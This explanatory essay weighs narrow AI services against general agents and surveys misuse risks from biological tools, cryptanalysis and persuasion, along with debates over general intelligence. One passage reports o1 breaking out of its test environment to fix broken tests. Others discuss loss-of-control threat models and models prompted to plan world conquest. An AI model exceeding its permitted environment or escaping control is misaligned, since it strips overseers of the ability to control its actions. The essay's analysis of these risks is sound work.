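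Services could also do harm by being good at the wrong thing. Companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to choose messages for their appeal, whether or not they are true, and the people affected often welcome the result. Alexander connects this with a concern of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, that it is fairly easy to train a system to increase clicks or profits, which a computer can count, but much harder to train one to give readers something of real value. Better AI, even without general intelligence, may therefore help organisations increase what they can measure at the expense of what they cannot.

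Two further risks involve general agents. Services that exchange information and act on one another's results might together behave like an agent that nobody designed, and Drexler says there is no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents. Someone might also use the services to build a general agent deliberately, which Drexler expects to happen unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that superhuman services for security and monitoring will exist by then, so that people can keep such an agent in check, but this would require the services to arrive well before the agents.

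### Why AlphaZero stays a board-game player

Drexler's case is about what people have reason to build. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), the philosopher Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue that a specialised system cannot turn into a general agent simply by becoming more intelligent, using AlphaZero's chess as their example. Some writers fear that this could happen without anyone intending it.

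Jebari and Lundborg start from a standard philosophical account of action, on which an agent needs both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. A better map makes a destination easier to reach, but it doesn't determine where the traveller wants to go. Beliefs and desires in this thin sense involve no feelings. To desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about, so even a thermostat has a desire to turn on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain reading.

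Beliefs and desires also change in different ways. An agent can get new beliefs by observing the world, as a person does when they look out of the window to check whether it is raining, but observation cannot show it what it ought to want. It can get new desires only from the desires it already has or from some outside influence, such as a programmer.

Jebari and Lundborg then grade desires by how "productive" they are, meaning how varied the situations are in which they can direct behaviour. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it combines with the belief that there is salad nearby to produce a desire to eat the salad, and in another place it would produce a different desire. AlphaZero's desire to bring the pieces on a digital board into a winning position can produce a narrower desire, to move a pawn from d2 to d3. If AlphaZero had the broader desire to win chess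 matches, they say, it would try to persuade people to play against it. A desire can only produce others within its own range, so AlphaZero will remain a specialised agent however well it plays.

Jebari and Lundborg apply the same reasoning to an example from the physicist Max Tegmark. A program steers a game character who has to rescue sheep, and it learns to avoid a wolf because the character can't rescue any sheep if it dies. Tegmark sees this as a drive for self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the program has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down earns the most points, and that it would not avoid a different predator. That may be true of a program trained in one maze, but it is less obvious for one trained in thousands of mazes with many kinds of predator.

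The first of Ngo's two main objections is that the published paper misquotes Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence by putting the word "its" before "goals". The extra word lets Jebari and Lundborg call AlphaZero superintelligent with respect to its one narrow goal, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure requires success at many different goals. Ngo points out that on the altered definition a rock would be superintelligent if its goal were to do nothing. This objection affects their terminology more than their argument, since Ngo agrees that intelligence and agency are different.

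The second objection is more serious. If desires come only from earlier desires, it is hard to see how an AI gets its first one. Ngo answers that it comes from training. Before a network learns to play the video game StarCraft, its settings are random and it has no desires. An optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the network after each round of practice, changes those settings until the network reliably tries to win. If the practice were varied enough, the same process might produce a general agent. Whether Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion holds then depends on how the same machine is described. It holds if the optimiser is an outside influence on the network, and fails if the two are a single system that has changed itself.

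They had allowed that programmers or natural selection could install productive desires, so they can accept most of this. But then their result rules out little more than AlphaZero coming to care about something other than chess through chess alone. Developers who train a model on thousands of different tasks are supplying the outside influence that their argument does not cover, whether or not they mean to make a general agent.

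Jebari and Lundborg considered a machine with a broad desire and little intelligence, which they called Iron Ore AI. It is instructed to produce pig iron from iron ore, and as it becomes more intelligent it discovers that there is ore under people's houses. They thought that nobody was likely to build such a machine by mistake, and that it did not resemble existing AI. This part of the paper is now out of date. Anyone can now give the same instruction to a chatbot that tries to carry out whatever its user types. That disposition can direct behaviour in almost any situation, which makes it about as productive as a desire can be.

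### Why buyers might prefer general agents

Since specialised systems do not become general agents by themselves, much depends on whether people want general agents enough to build them. Drexler said such agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what services provide. Critics have mostly objected to this claim.

Competition creates some pressure to make AI systems autonomous. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that people who wait for a human to approve each step will lose to people who do not. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to prepare a report and a person takes one hour to check it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job shrinks from ten hours to about 65 minutes, 60 of which are spent on the check. Dropping the check would then make the work about twelve times faster again, so the faster the AI becomes, the more there is to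 gain by removing the human. Gwern also notes that human supervisors can lower quality. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, human judgement was valuable at first, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Customers want the result, not the advice. A driver who asks for directions would usually rather be at the destination already. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools, because an agent can always choose to only give advice, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also leaves out the harm mistakes can cause, and a hospital or a bank might pay extra for a system that cannot act alone.

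Gwern's examples are better evidence for autonomy than for generality. A program that trades shares without human approval is autonomous but very narrow, and Drexler's model easily allows for it. The claim that there is pressure towards generality needs a separate argument, which Ngo gave in *Comments on CAIS* (2019).

Ngo observes that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and that AI services may need to share faculties too. Programs that answer customers' letters and programs that draft contracts both have to read well, follow an argument and guess what somebody wants. Building these abilities once takes less work than building them twice, and if the combined system can also pick up new tasks quickly, nobody has to train a new service for each one. Many tasks are also hard to divide. While writing comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression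 of them in mind and kept revising it, and could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Engineers can impose a division, but systems that learn their own internal organisation tend to outperform those whose parts people have specified.

Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. A service that assigns work to all the others would be especially worrying, because it would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods.

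Alexander raised a related doubt about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, which people handle with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler replies that a system with broad knowledge, able to reason across many fields and learn as it goes, could still be providing a service. That is fair, but "service" then describes the job rather than the system doing it, and safety depends on whether the system stays within the limits of that job.

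Drexler doubts that leaders will hand over their own decisions, because generals and politicians like power, strategy moves slowly enough for them to think, and they would rather choose from a set of good options than have a machine guess what they want. This is plausible, but leaders may still be willing to replace everyone below them, and the argument assumes that they have something to contribute. Ngo expects that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, competition will remove the chief executive, and the company's systems will merge into a single system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and takes it more seriously than other accounts of how AI might go wrong.

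### The forecast after language models

Drexler made one claim in 2018 that events tested almost at once. Asked whether a single system might learn everything, he said he did not think this was "a coherent idea". A system that learns by trial and error needs a reward, and he could not see what single reward would teach organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after his report came out. Predicting the next word turned out to be one objective that covers both chemistry and Greek, because people have written about both. (The robots need other kinds of data.)

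In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He judged that its picture of AI development still held up well, though language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened his claim that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, and that general agents now looked easier to build and likely to appear.

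He also found some support for his view in language models, which had acquired wide knowledge by predicting text, without pursuing goals in the world. This confirmed that a system can learn without acting. Language models also made specialisation easier, since a developer could turn a general model into a translator or a coding assistant with instructions and a little further training. He was less reassured by how readily the same model would play the part of an agent when prompted, even one that proposed plans for world conquest. He still expected people to be the main threat, through malice, ambition or carelessness.

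The companies that build these models have since worked hard to make them act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they do so because it makes business sense and because users want it. The page argues that training for effectiveness also makes a model more driven, whatever its developers intend. It describes how o1, an OpenAI model, was given a limited task but broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. One episode doesn't show how often this happens, but it is evidence against the idea that a limited task is enough to limit a system's methods.

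Drexler expected developers to achieve broad capability by combining narrow systems, but by 2026 they had mostly achieved it by training one large model on almost everything. He was also wrong about demand for general agents, which are now ordinary commercial products.

Drexler's account of how work would be organised has held up better. Models often work in large teams in which one draws up a plan, others carry out parts of it, and another reviews the results, much like his coordinated services. But the members of such a team may all be copies of one model with different instructions. Drexler wanted systems to check one another and stressed that the checkers must be diverse. A reviewer with the same training as the model whose work it checks is likely to have the same blind spots, and if the shared model has a hidden fault, every copy has it.

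Specialised systems also keep an advantage where a task has a clear measure of success and its own kind of data, or where speed and cost matter a great deal. A phone has to recognise its owner's face in an instant on battery power, so a giant language model would be impractical. A chess engine can examine millions of positions in a second on an ordinary computer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from protein data. Even in language, Drexler could cite experiments in which small models trained for one task outperformed much larger general ones, although the small models had learned partly from the large ones' answers.

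Whether specialised or general systems perform better matters less for risk than it might seem, because a general agent can use specialised programs. An agent that plays chess badly can run a chess engine, just as a person can. An assessor who tests the agent alone will underestimate what it can do with the software it can access.

Drexler's view of AI research has proved the most accurate part of his forecast. Models write training data for other models, grade their answers and help to write the code that trains them. The gains spread through an industry of people and programs, and they did not require an agent that rewrites itself. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who feared a sudden escape by a single machine, but it also means that progress can accelerate without a single event to serve as a warning.

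The hope that services would help to contain later agents is harder to defend. It relied on people having superhuman services before anyone had a capable general agent. Such a gap was easy to imagine when services came from separate narrow systems. Now a model that provides a security service can also run as an agent if it is given different instructions and a few more permissions. Defenders may still have more computing power than an attacker, or earlier access to the best models, but they cannot count on a long head start.

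## The case that narrow capability is dangerous enough

Drexler thought that the people who use AI services would be more dangerous than the services themselves. That worry doesn't depend on the rest of his forecast, and it supports the view that an AI good at only one thing could help cause a catastrophe. When somebody misuses an AI, that person chooses the aim, makes the plan and does whatever the AI cannot. A poisoner, for example, already has a motive, a victim and a way into the house, so the AI only has to supply the poison. It doesn't need the abilities that escaping human control would take, such as a model of its own situation.

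*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, accepts that loss of control depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI). But it points out that an expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological abilities. Because AI progress has been uneven, the article predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". It also warns that people who think AGI is distant, or too vague to discuss, may ignore every warning about AI.

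The article's example of narrow AI helping a non-expert build a dirty bomb fits less well, because a non-expert lacks many skills at once. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a harmful project has ten steps and every one must succeed. An expert with a 90 per cent chance at nine of them and a 1 per cent chance at the tenth would succeed about once in 260 attempts. A narrow tool that raises the tenth step to 90 per cent raises the overall chance to 35 per cent. A novice with a 10 per cent chance at every step gains almost nothing from the same tool, going from one chance in ten billion to about one in a billion. An assistant that raised the novice's chance to 50 per cent at every step would bring the overall chance to about one in a thousand. A narrow AI is therefore most dangerous when used by someone who can nearly do the harm already.

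### Dangers without a general agent

Ngo doubts that specialised services can compete with general agents, but he has also asked what dangers would remain if AI never became an autonomous general agent. He calls his answers very speculative.

One danger is totalitarianism. A dictator needs soldiers, clerks and informers, any of whom may refuse an order. The more of their work AI does, the fewer people the dictator has to keep loyal. In Ngo's extreme case, a single dictator rules the whole world permanently. Another danger is war between great powers. AI might help a country find the submarines that its rival relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would make both sides quicker to launch their weapons. It might also lead to new weapons that are more destructive than nuclear ones or easier to build.

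Ngo thinks a narrow system could learn to manipulate people. His reasons are that plenty of people can give it feedback, that influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and that human psychology changes so slowly that old data stays useful. He distinguishes propaganda, which targets whole electorates, from what he calls mind-hacking, which targets a particular politician or official.

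Ngo expects ordinary institutions to cope with several of these dangers. Mind-hacking would threaten powerful people, who would soon outlaw it, though propaganda would be harder to suppress. Addictive AI might become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe, because people would learn to avoid it, as most avoid heroin. If one AI system ran an electricity grid, a single bug could do enormous damage, but he thinks people distrust AI enough to guard against that.

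### Biological design tools

The argument fits biology well because many of the AI tools used there are narrow. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" programs that learn from biological data. Scientists use them to design proteins and drugs, but someone might use the same abilities to make a disease more dangerous. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead suggests that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots, which have had most of the attention.

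The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to grade AI biological tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a count of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the assessors examined 57 of the most advanced. They rated 13 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning in need of a closer look. About eight of the 13 Red tools are fully open source, so anyone can download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a separate survey of 375 biological tools, only 3 per cent of which had any safeguards.

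A Red rating is not an estimate of how likely an attack is. Designs from these tools often fail when scientists test them, and an attacker would still need equipment, materials and laboratory skill. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND said "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The need for expertise keeps most people from misusing the tools but is much less of an obstacle to a government with its own laboratories.

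### An attack on a signature scheme

A digital signature scheme lets a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website. HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a new American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better way to attack it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

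HAWK's security depends on a mathematical structure called a lattice. Researchers had already proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they did not know whether that could be done. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the promised security, and the scheme would have lost much of its appeal.

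The person running the project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattice-based cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. A second project, which needed even less human expertise, targeted a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first the model kept reporting that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on existing attacks. Once the software was set up, the researcher did little more than give the model a goal and tell it several times to look for something worth publishing. Within about a week, it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

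Other models have similar skills. The Hacker News (2026) reported on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of 191 code-breaking tasks. Five models each broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes in its easier tier, and six to 12 full-strength schemes in the next tier.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

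| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters had ample opportunity to do well. They included four world champions, and they chose the topics. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

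Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

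In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Among people who answered a later survey, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations. They also paid people to sit through the conversations, which a political campaign cannot usually do. An AI with this skill could still do harm where one conversation is enough, as when a fraudster needs a victim to transfer money the same afternoon.

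### Dangerous skills in general-purpose models

The HAWK attack and the persuasion results both came from general-purpose models rather than narrow systems. The attack came from Mythos Preview, and the persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini with instructions to argue from facts. The persuaders' breadth may even explain their skill, since a model needs wide knowledge to produce dozens of relevant claims about any of ten different policies. That is some evidence against Ngo's idea that a narrow system could learn manipulation as a fairly isolated task, though a program that exploited people's loneliness might need much less knowledge.

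Biology is a mixed case. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks, although further training may close the gap. But Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that general-purpose agents built on language models could already take the first steps in operating these narrow tools.

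Scientists who use these tools have to know which one suits the job, how to prepare its inputs and what its output means. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, warns that an agent could do this work for people who lack the training. It adds that agents and tools together might give experts abilities that neither could alone. An agent that does this work supplies some of the generality that the original argument left to the human, much like the assistant in the ten-step example that helps a novice at every stage.

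The argument therefore holds only if it is reworded to say that one dangerous skill is enough for misuse, however many harmless skills the same system has. Generality still matters to misuse, because a broad model can help many more people and its purpose gives little indication of which dangerous skills it has. So the argument doesn't show that assessors should concentrate on narrow systems. Anthropic notes that within a year language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

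However, a narrow system can be harder to control than a general one. A company that runs a large model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but nobody can recall an open-source tool once people have copies of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards for specialised biological and chemical tools tend to lag behind those for general models.

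### Trusting a narrow system too far

A narrow system can also do harm that nobody intends, because people trust it with a job it does badly. An early case involved sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a program to predict which patients would develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

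Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the program in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The program had calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers checked these scores against a clinical definition of sepsis, excluding scores calculated after a clinician had acted.

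Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the program gave the first a higher score 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance and the 76 to 83 per cent Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only about 12 per cent of those alerts were correct. The alerts were useful even less often, because clinicians had given antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught.

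The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to how Epic defined its target. The developers identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The program also used antibiotics as a clue, but a doctor who orders them probably already suspects an infection, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already knew. It could predict to some extent when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but hospitals had bought it to find the cases clinicians would miss. Singh's study measured accuracy, not deaths, so it doesn't show how many patients were harmed as a result.

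This case suggests that Ngo is too confident that distrust of AI will protect important services, since many hospitals installed the program before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. Epic released a better version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 82 to 92 per cent of the time. Even so, at a setting that caught 60 per cent of cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of its alerts were false, depending on the hospital system. In another test, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the share ranked correctly fell from 86 to 62 per cent when they counted every score and not just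 each patient's highest. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original program.

### Whether people can respond in time

A sceptic could grant all of this and reply that such harms have limits, because people notice them and respond. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme, and Epic rebuilt its program. Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) treats the HAWK episode as good news about the review process. Websites can demand proof of identity from anyone who wants to message thousands of voters. A biological design tool does not resist these measures, whereas an AI that had escaped control would work against the people trying to correct it.

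Narrow systems cannot adapt, which is a good reason to expect most of their failures to stay limited. This is less reassuring about misuse, because the person using the tool can adapt. If defenders close one route, a determined attacker will look for another. The sceptic cannot rely on the system's narrowness here, because the central argument already assumes that a human does the planning.

The response may also come too late. HAWK was close to the best case, because nobody had deployed the scheme and Anthropic told its designers in June, a month before publishing the attack. A criminal or an intelligence agency would have kept the attack secret. Even when the discoverers are honest, checking an attack can take longer than finding it. The model took a week to develop its attack on the weakened version of AES, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it worked.

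Teran notes that biological weaknesses are far harder to patch than weaknesses in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute, and an outbreak spreads in the meantime. Governments can prepare by screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for unusual diseases and improving air quality in public buildings. These measures help most if they are in place before an attack.

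Ngo's fear of totalitarianism poses a different problem for the sceptic, because a government that uses AI to watch and silence its subjects takes away their ability to respond. The AI could be quite narrow. It might only recognise faces and sort messages, while a small group of loyal officials decided whom to arrest.

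## The case that the distinction is badly drawn

The arguments so far assume that some AI systems are narrow and others general, and that people are the standard example of general intelligence. Several researchers reject one or both of these assumptions. If they are right, the claim that only a general AI could escape human control may be false, or too vague to test.

### Humans as specialists

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the company AMI Labs, said on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence only looks general. He gave the example of chess, where a strong player has to explore and remember a huge tree of possible moves, and argued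 that human brains are too slow and forgetful to do this well. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says a $30 gadget could not beat us at chess if our intelligence were general.

LeCun and three co-authors develop the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, and writing a program that beats him is no longer hard. Evolution made people very good at what mattered for survival, such as seeing and walking, and these feel easy although engineers have found them hard to reproduce. Goldfeder and colleagues think that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

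Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as its goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks people cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system picks up new skills. This is close to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, except that they object to calling such a system general and to using people as the benchmark.

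Goldfeder and colleagues think a definition of the field's goal should be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that each of the well-known definitions fails at least one of these criteria. Legg and Hutter's is unachievable, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. Definitions based on the breadth of human ability are inconsistent, because they call a limited range of abilities general. However, the goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is not easy to measure. A system's speed of learning depends on which tasks the tester picks, and they leave open which tasks count as useful.

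They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. An AI with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, and learning one task can interfere with another. They doubt that a single system will ever be as good as two specialists at both protein folding and laundry folding. That is plausible for two tasks with so little in common, but they acknowledge that tasks with a shared structure can help each other. They also treat some large language models as evidence for specialisation, because these models send each input to a few specialised parts of the network. Even if such a model is seen as a group of specialists, a risk assessor still has to deal with one system that has all their skills.

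Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in public that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter define it. By general intelligence Hassabis meant a design that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared brains and large AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any calculation any computer can. He granted that a finite system has to specialise to some degree. He was amazed that people, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

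Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. This is a fair reply to the comparison with Turing machines, because a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited memory and time, and nobody would call it intelligent. Their argument is weaker against the example of the 747. They say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but people did not evolve to design airliners. If that range includes aeronautics, it is wide enough to count as "general" in the sense most people mean.

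Much of this dispute is about terminology. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as people "in all domains, including science". He made a similar prediction elsewhere, and a commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that most people would call such a machine AGI.

LeCun is nevertheless unworried (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The claim that human intelligence is specialised cannot justify his confidence, because he expects machines to equal people across the whole human range. He thinks that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate, and that people will go on directing AI systems as a professor directs even very clever research students. Most people who fear loss of control agree that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate, but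 worry that an AI with some other goal would find power useful.

### The no free lunch theorem

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet gave the objection a mathematical form. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that "we know this for a fact" from the "no free lunch" theorem. The name refers to the fact that an algorithm that beats chance on some problems must do worse on others. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the theorem's two well-known versions. David Wolpert published one for learning from labelled examples in 1996, and Wolpert and William Macready one for optimisation, the search for the best option, in 1997.

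*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a simple version that can be proved by counting. Suppose a rule assigns one of k possible labels to each of n possible inputs. A learner has seen the labels of m inputs and has to guess the rest.

- Exactly k^(n−m) rules fit what the learner has seen.
- For any unseen input, each of the k labels is correct under exactly k^(n−m−1) of those rules.

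Each label is therefore correct under 1/k of the remaining rules. If all rules are equally likely, every learning method will be right about an unseen input 1/k of the time on average.

A hypothetical machine has four buttons, each of which lights either a green or a red lamp. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to wire it. Somebody presses the first three buttons and gets green every time, which leaves two possible wirings.

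| Wiring | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Button 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | green | green | green | green |
| B | green | green | green | red |

A learner that expects the pattern to continue is right under A and wrong under B, and the reverse is true of a learner that expects the colour to change. The other 14 wirings also form pairs that agree on the first three buttons and differ on the fourth, so any learner, however clever, will be right about the fourth button for 8 of the 16 wirings.

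This result depends on treating all 16 wirings as equally likely. Suppose instead that half of the machines are wired so that all four buttons light the same colour, green as often as red, and the other half are wired at random. After three greens, the fourth button will then light green nine times out of ten, so the learner that expects patterns to continue does far better than the perverse one.

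Yudkowsky made the same point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Someone who thought all sequences of coin tosses equally likely would still give the next toss a 50 per cent chance of tails after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Nobody reasons like this, because the world is full of regularities and is nothing like a uniform draw from all possible problems. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that, for much the same reason, many researchers have dismissed the theorem as having little bearing on real machine learning.

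Yudkowsky then used coins to show how one method can be more general than another in a world with regularities. A program that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more flexible. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so it starts at 50 per cent and rises to five in six after four heads and no tails. Within a few hundred tosses, its estimate will be close to the bias of any coin. But if the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule will settle on a one-third chance of heads, while a person will soon predict every toss.

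So a person can handle more kinds of sequence than Laplace's rule, which can handle more than the fixed guess. The extra generality reduces accuracy only a little. Even if the coin is fair and there is nothing to learn, Laplace's rule will do only slightly worse than a program that always predicts 50 per cent.

Chollet had also written that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. Yudkowsky replied that people have walked on the Moon, which octopuses can't do. No human ancestor lived there, but the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for people to apply what they learned on Earth. They would be helpless only in a universe where the past was no guide to the future.

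The theorem does rule out learning without assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience cannot supply the first assumption. They imagine creatures that each have a fixed, inborn rule for responding to inputs. Each day, any creature that responds wrongly dies, so after three days all the survivors have been right three times. But if the original population had every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors will do no better than chance on the fourth day. Real evolution could get started because simple mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones. For learning machines, Ebtekar and colleagues favour a similar bias towards short programs, much like the weighting in Legg and Hutter's formula. They concede that a specialised method with good background knowledge can do far better on its own subject.

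Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the theorem, which supports their claim that no single algorithm is best at every problem. It doesn't show that no AI could be better than people at every task people care about. Nearly all the possible rules in the theorem are patternless lists of labels that nobody has any reason to learn, and an AI's poor performance on those could offset its strong performance on the tasks people care about. AISafety.info, an introductory website, reports that some people have used the theorem to argue that worries about AGI are overblown. Yudkowsky tests such arguments by asking why they wouldn't also rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees. The theorem applies equally to both species, so it cannot explain the difference between them or exclude a similar difference between people and machines.

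*General agents contain world models* (2025) establishes a more useful limit by proving that training an agent to generalise across a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. An AI would therefore struggle where the world is hard to predict or data is scarce. People struggle there too, so the result limits what an AI could achieve but does not show that it would have to stay below human level.

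Chollet was right to the extent that nobody can call a system general without saying over what range. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. This is a good reason to distrust yes-or-no labels, because a system that barely passes one test of generality may fail a slightly different one, even though its abilities and any danger they pose are the same.

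### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, question the usual view that intelligence forms a single scale, along which AI progresses from narrow systems to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as "savant" systems, far better than people at some things and worse than most adults at others, such as counting. Developers would have to make a chatbot worse at many things to give it the abilities of a normal person. Schneider warns that people who expect AI that acts just like us to arrive before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

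Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many autistic people object to the idea of the savant, which has helped to stereotype them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to speak of "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's is fairly familiar and an octopus's much less so, but even an octopus, like us, has a body to feed and protect. AI shares no such history with us, so they expect it to have new combinations of strengths and weaknesses.

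Legg and Hutter define intelligence by the goals a system can achieve across different environments. Measuring this with a single number would require dividing mental work into types of task, weighting each type, scoring the system on every type and combining the results. Two equally reasonable models might give the same system very different scores. Even a person's generality depends on which environments and tasks are considered. People can do little at the bottom of the sea, and they echolocate far less well than dolphins.

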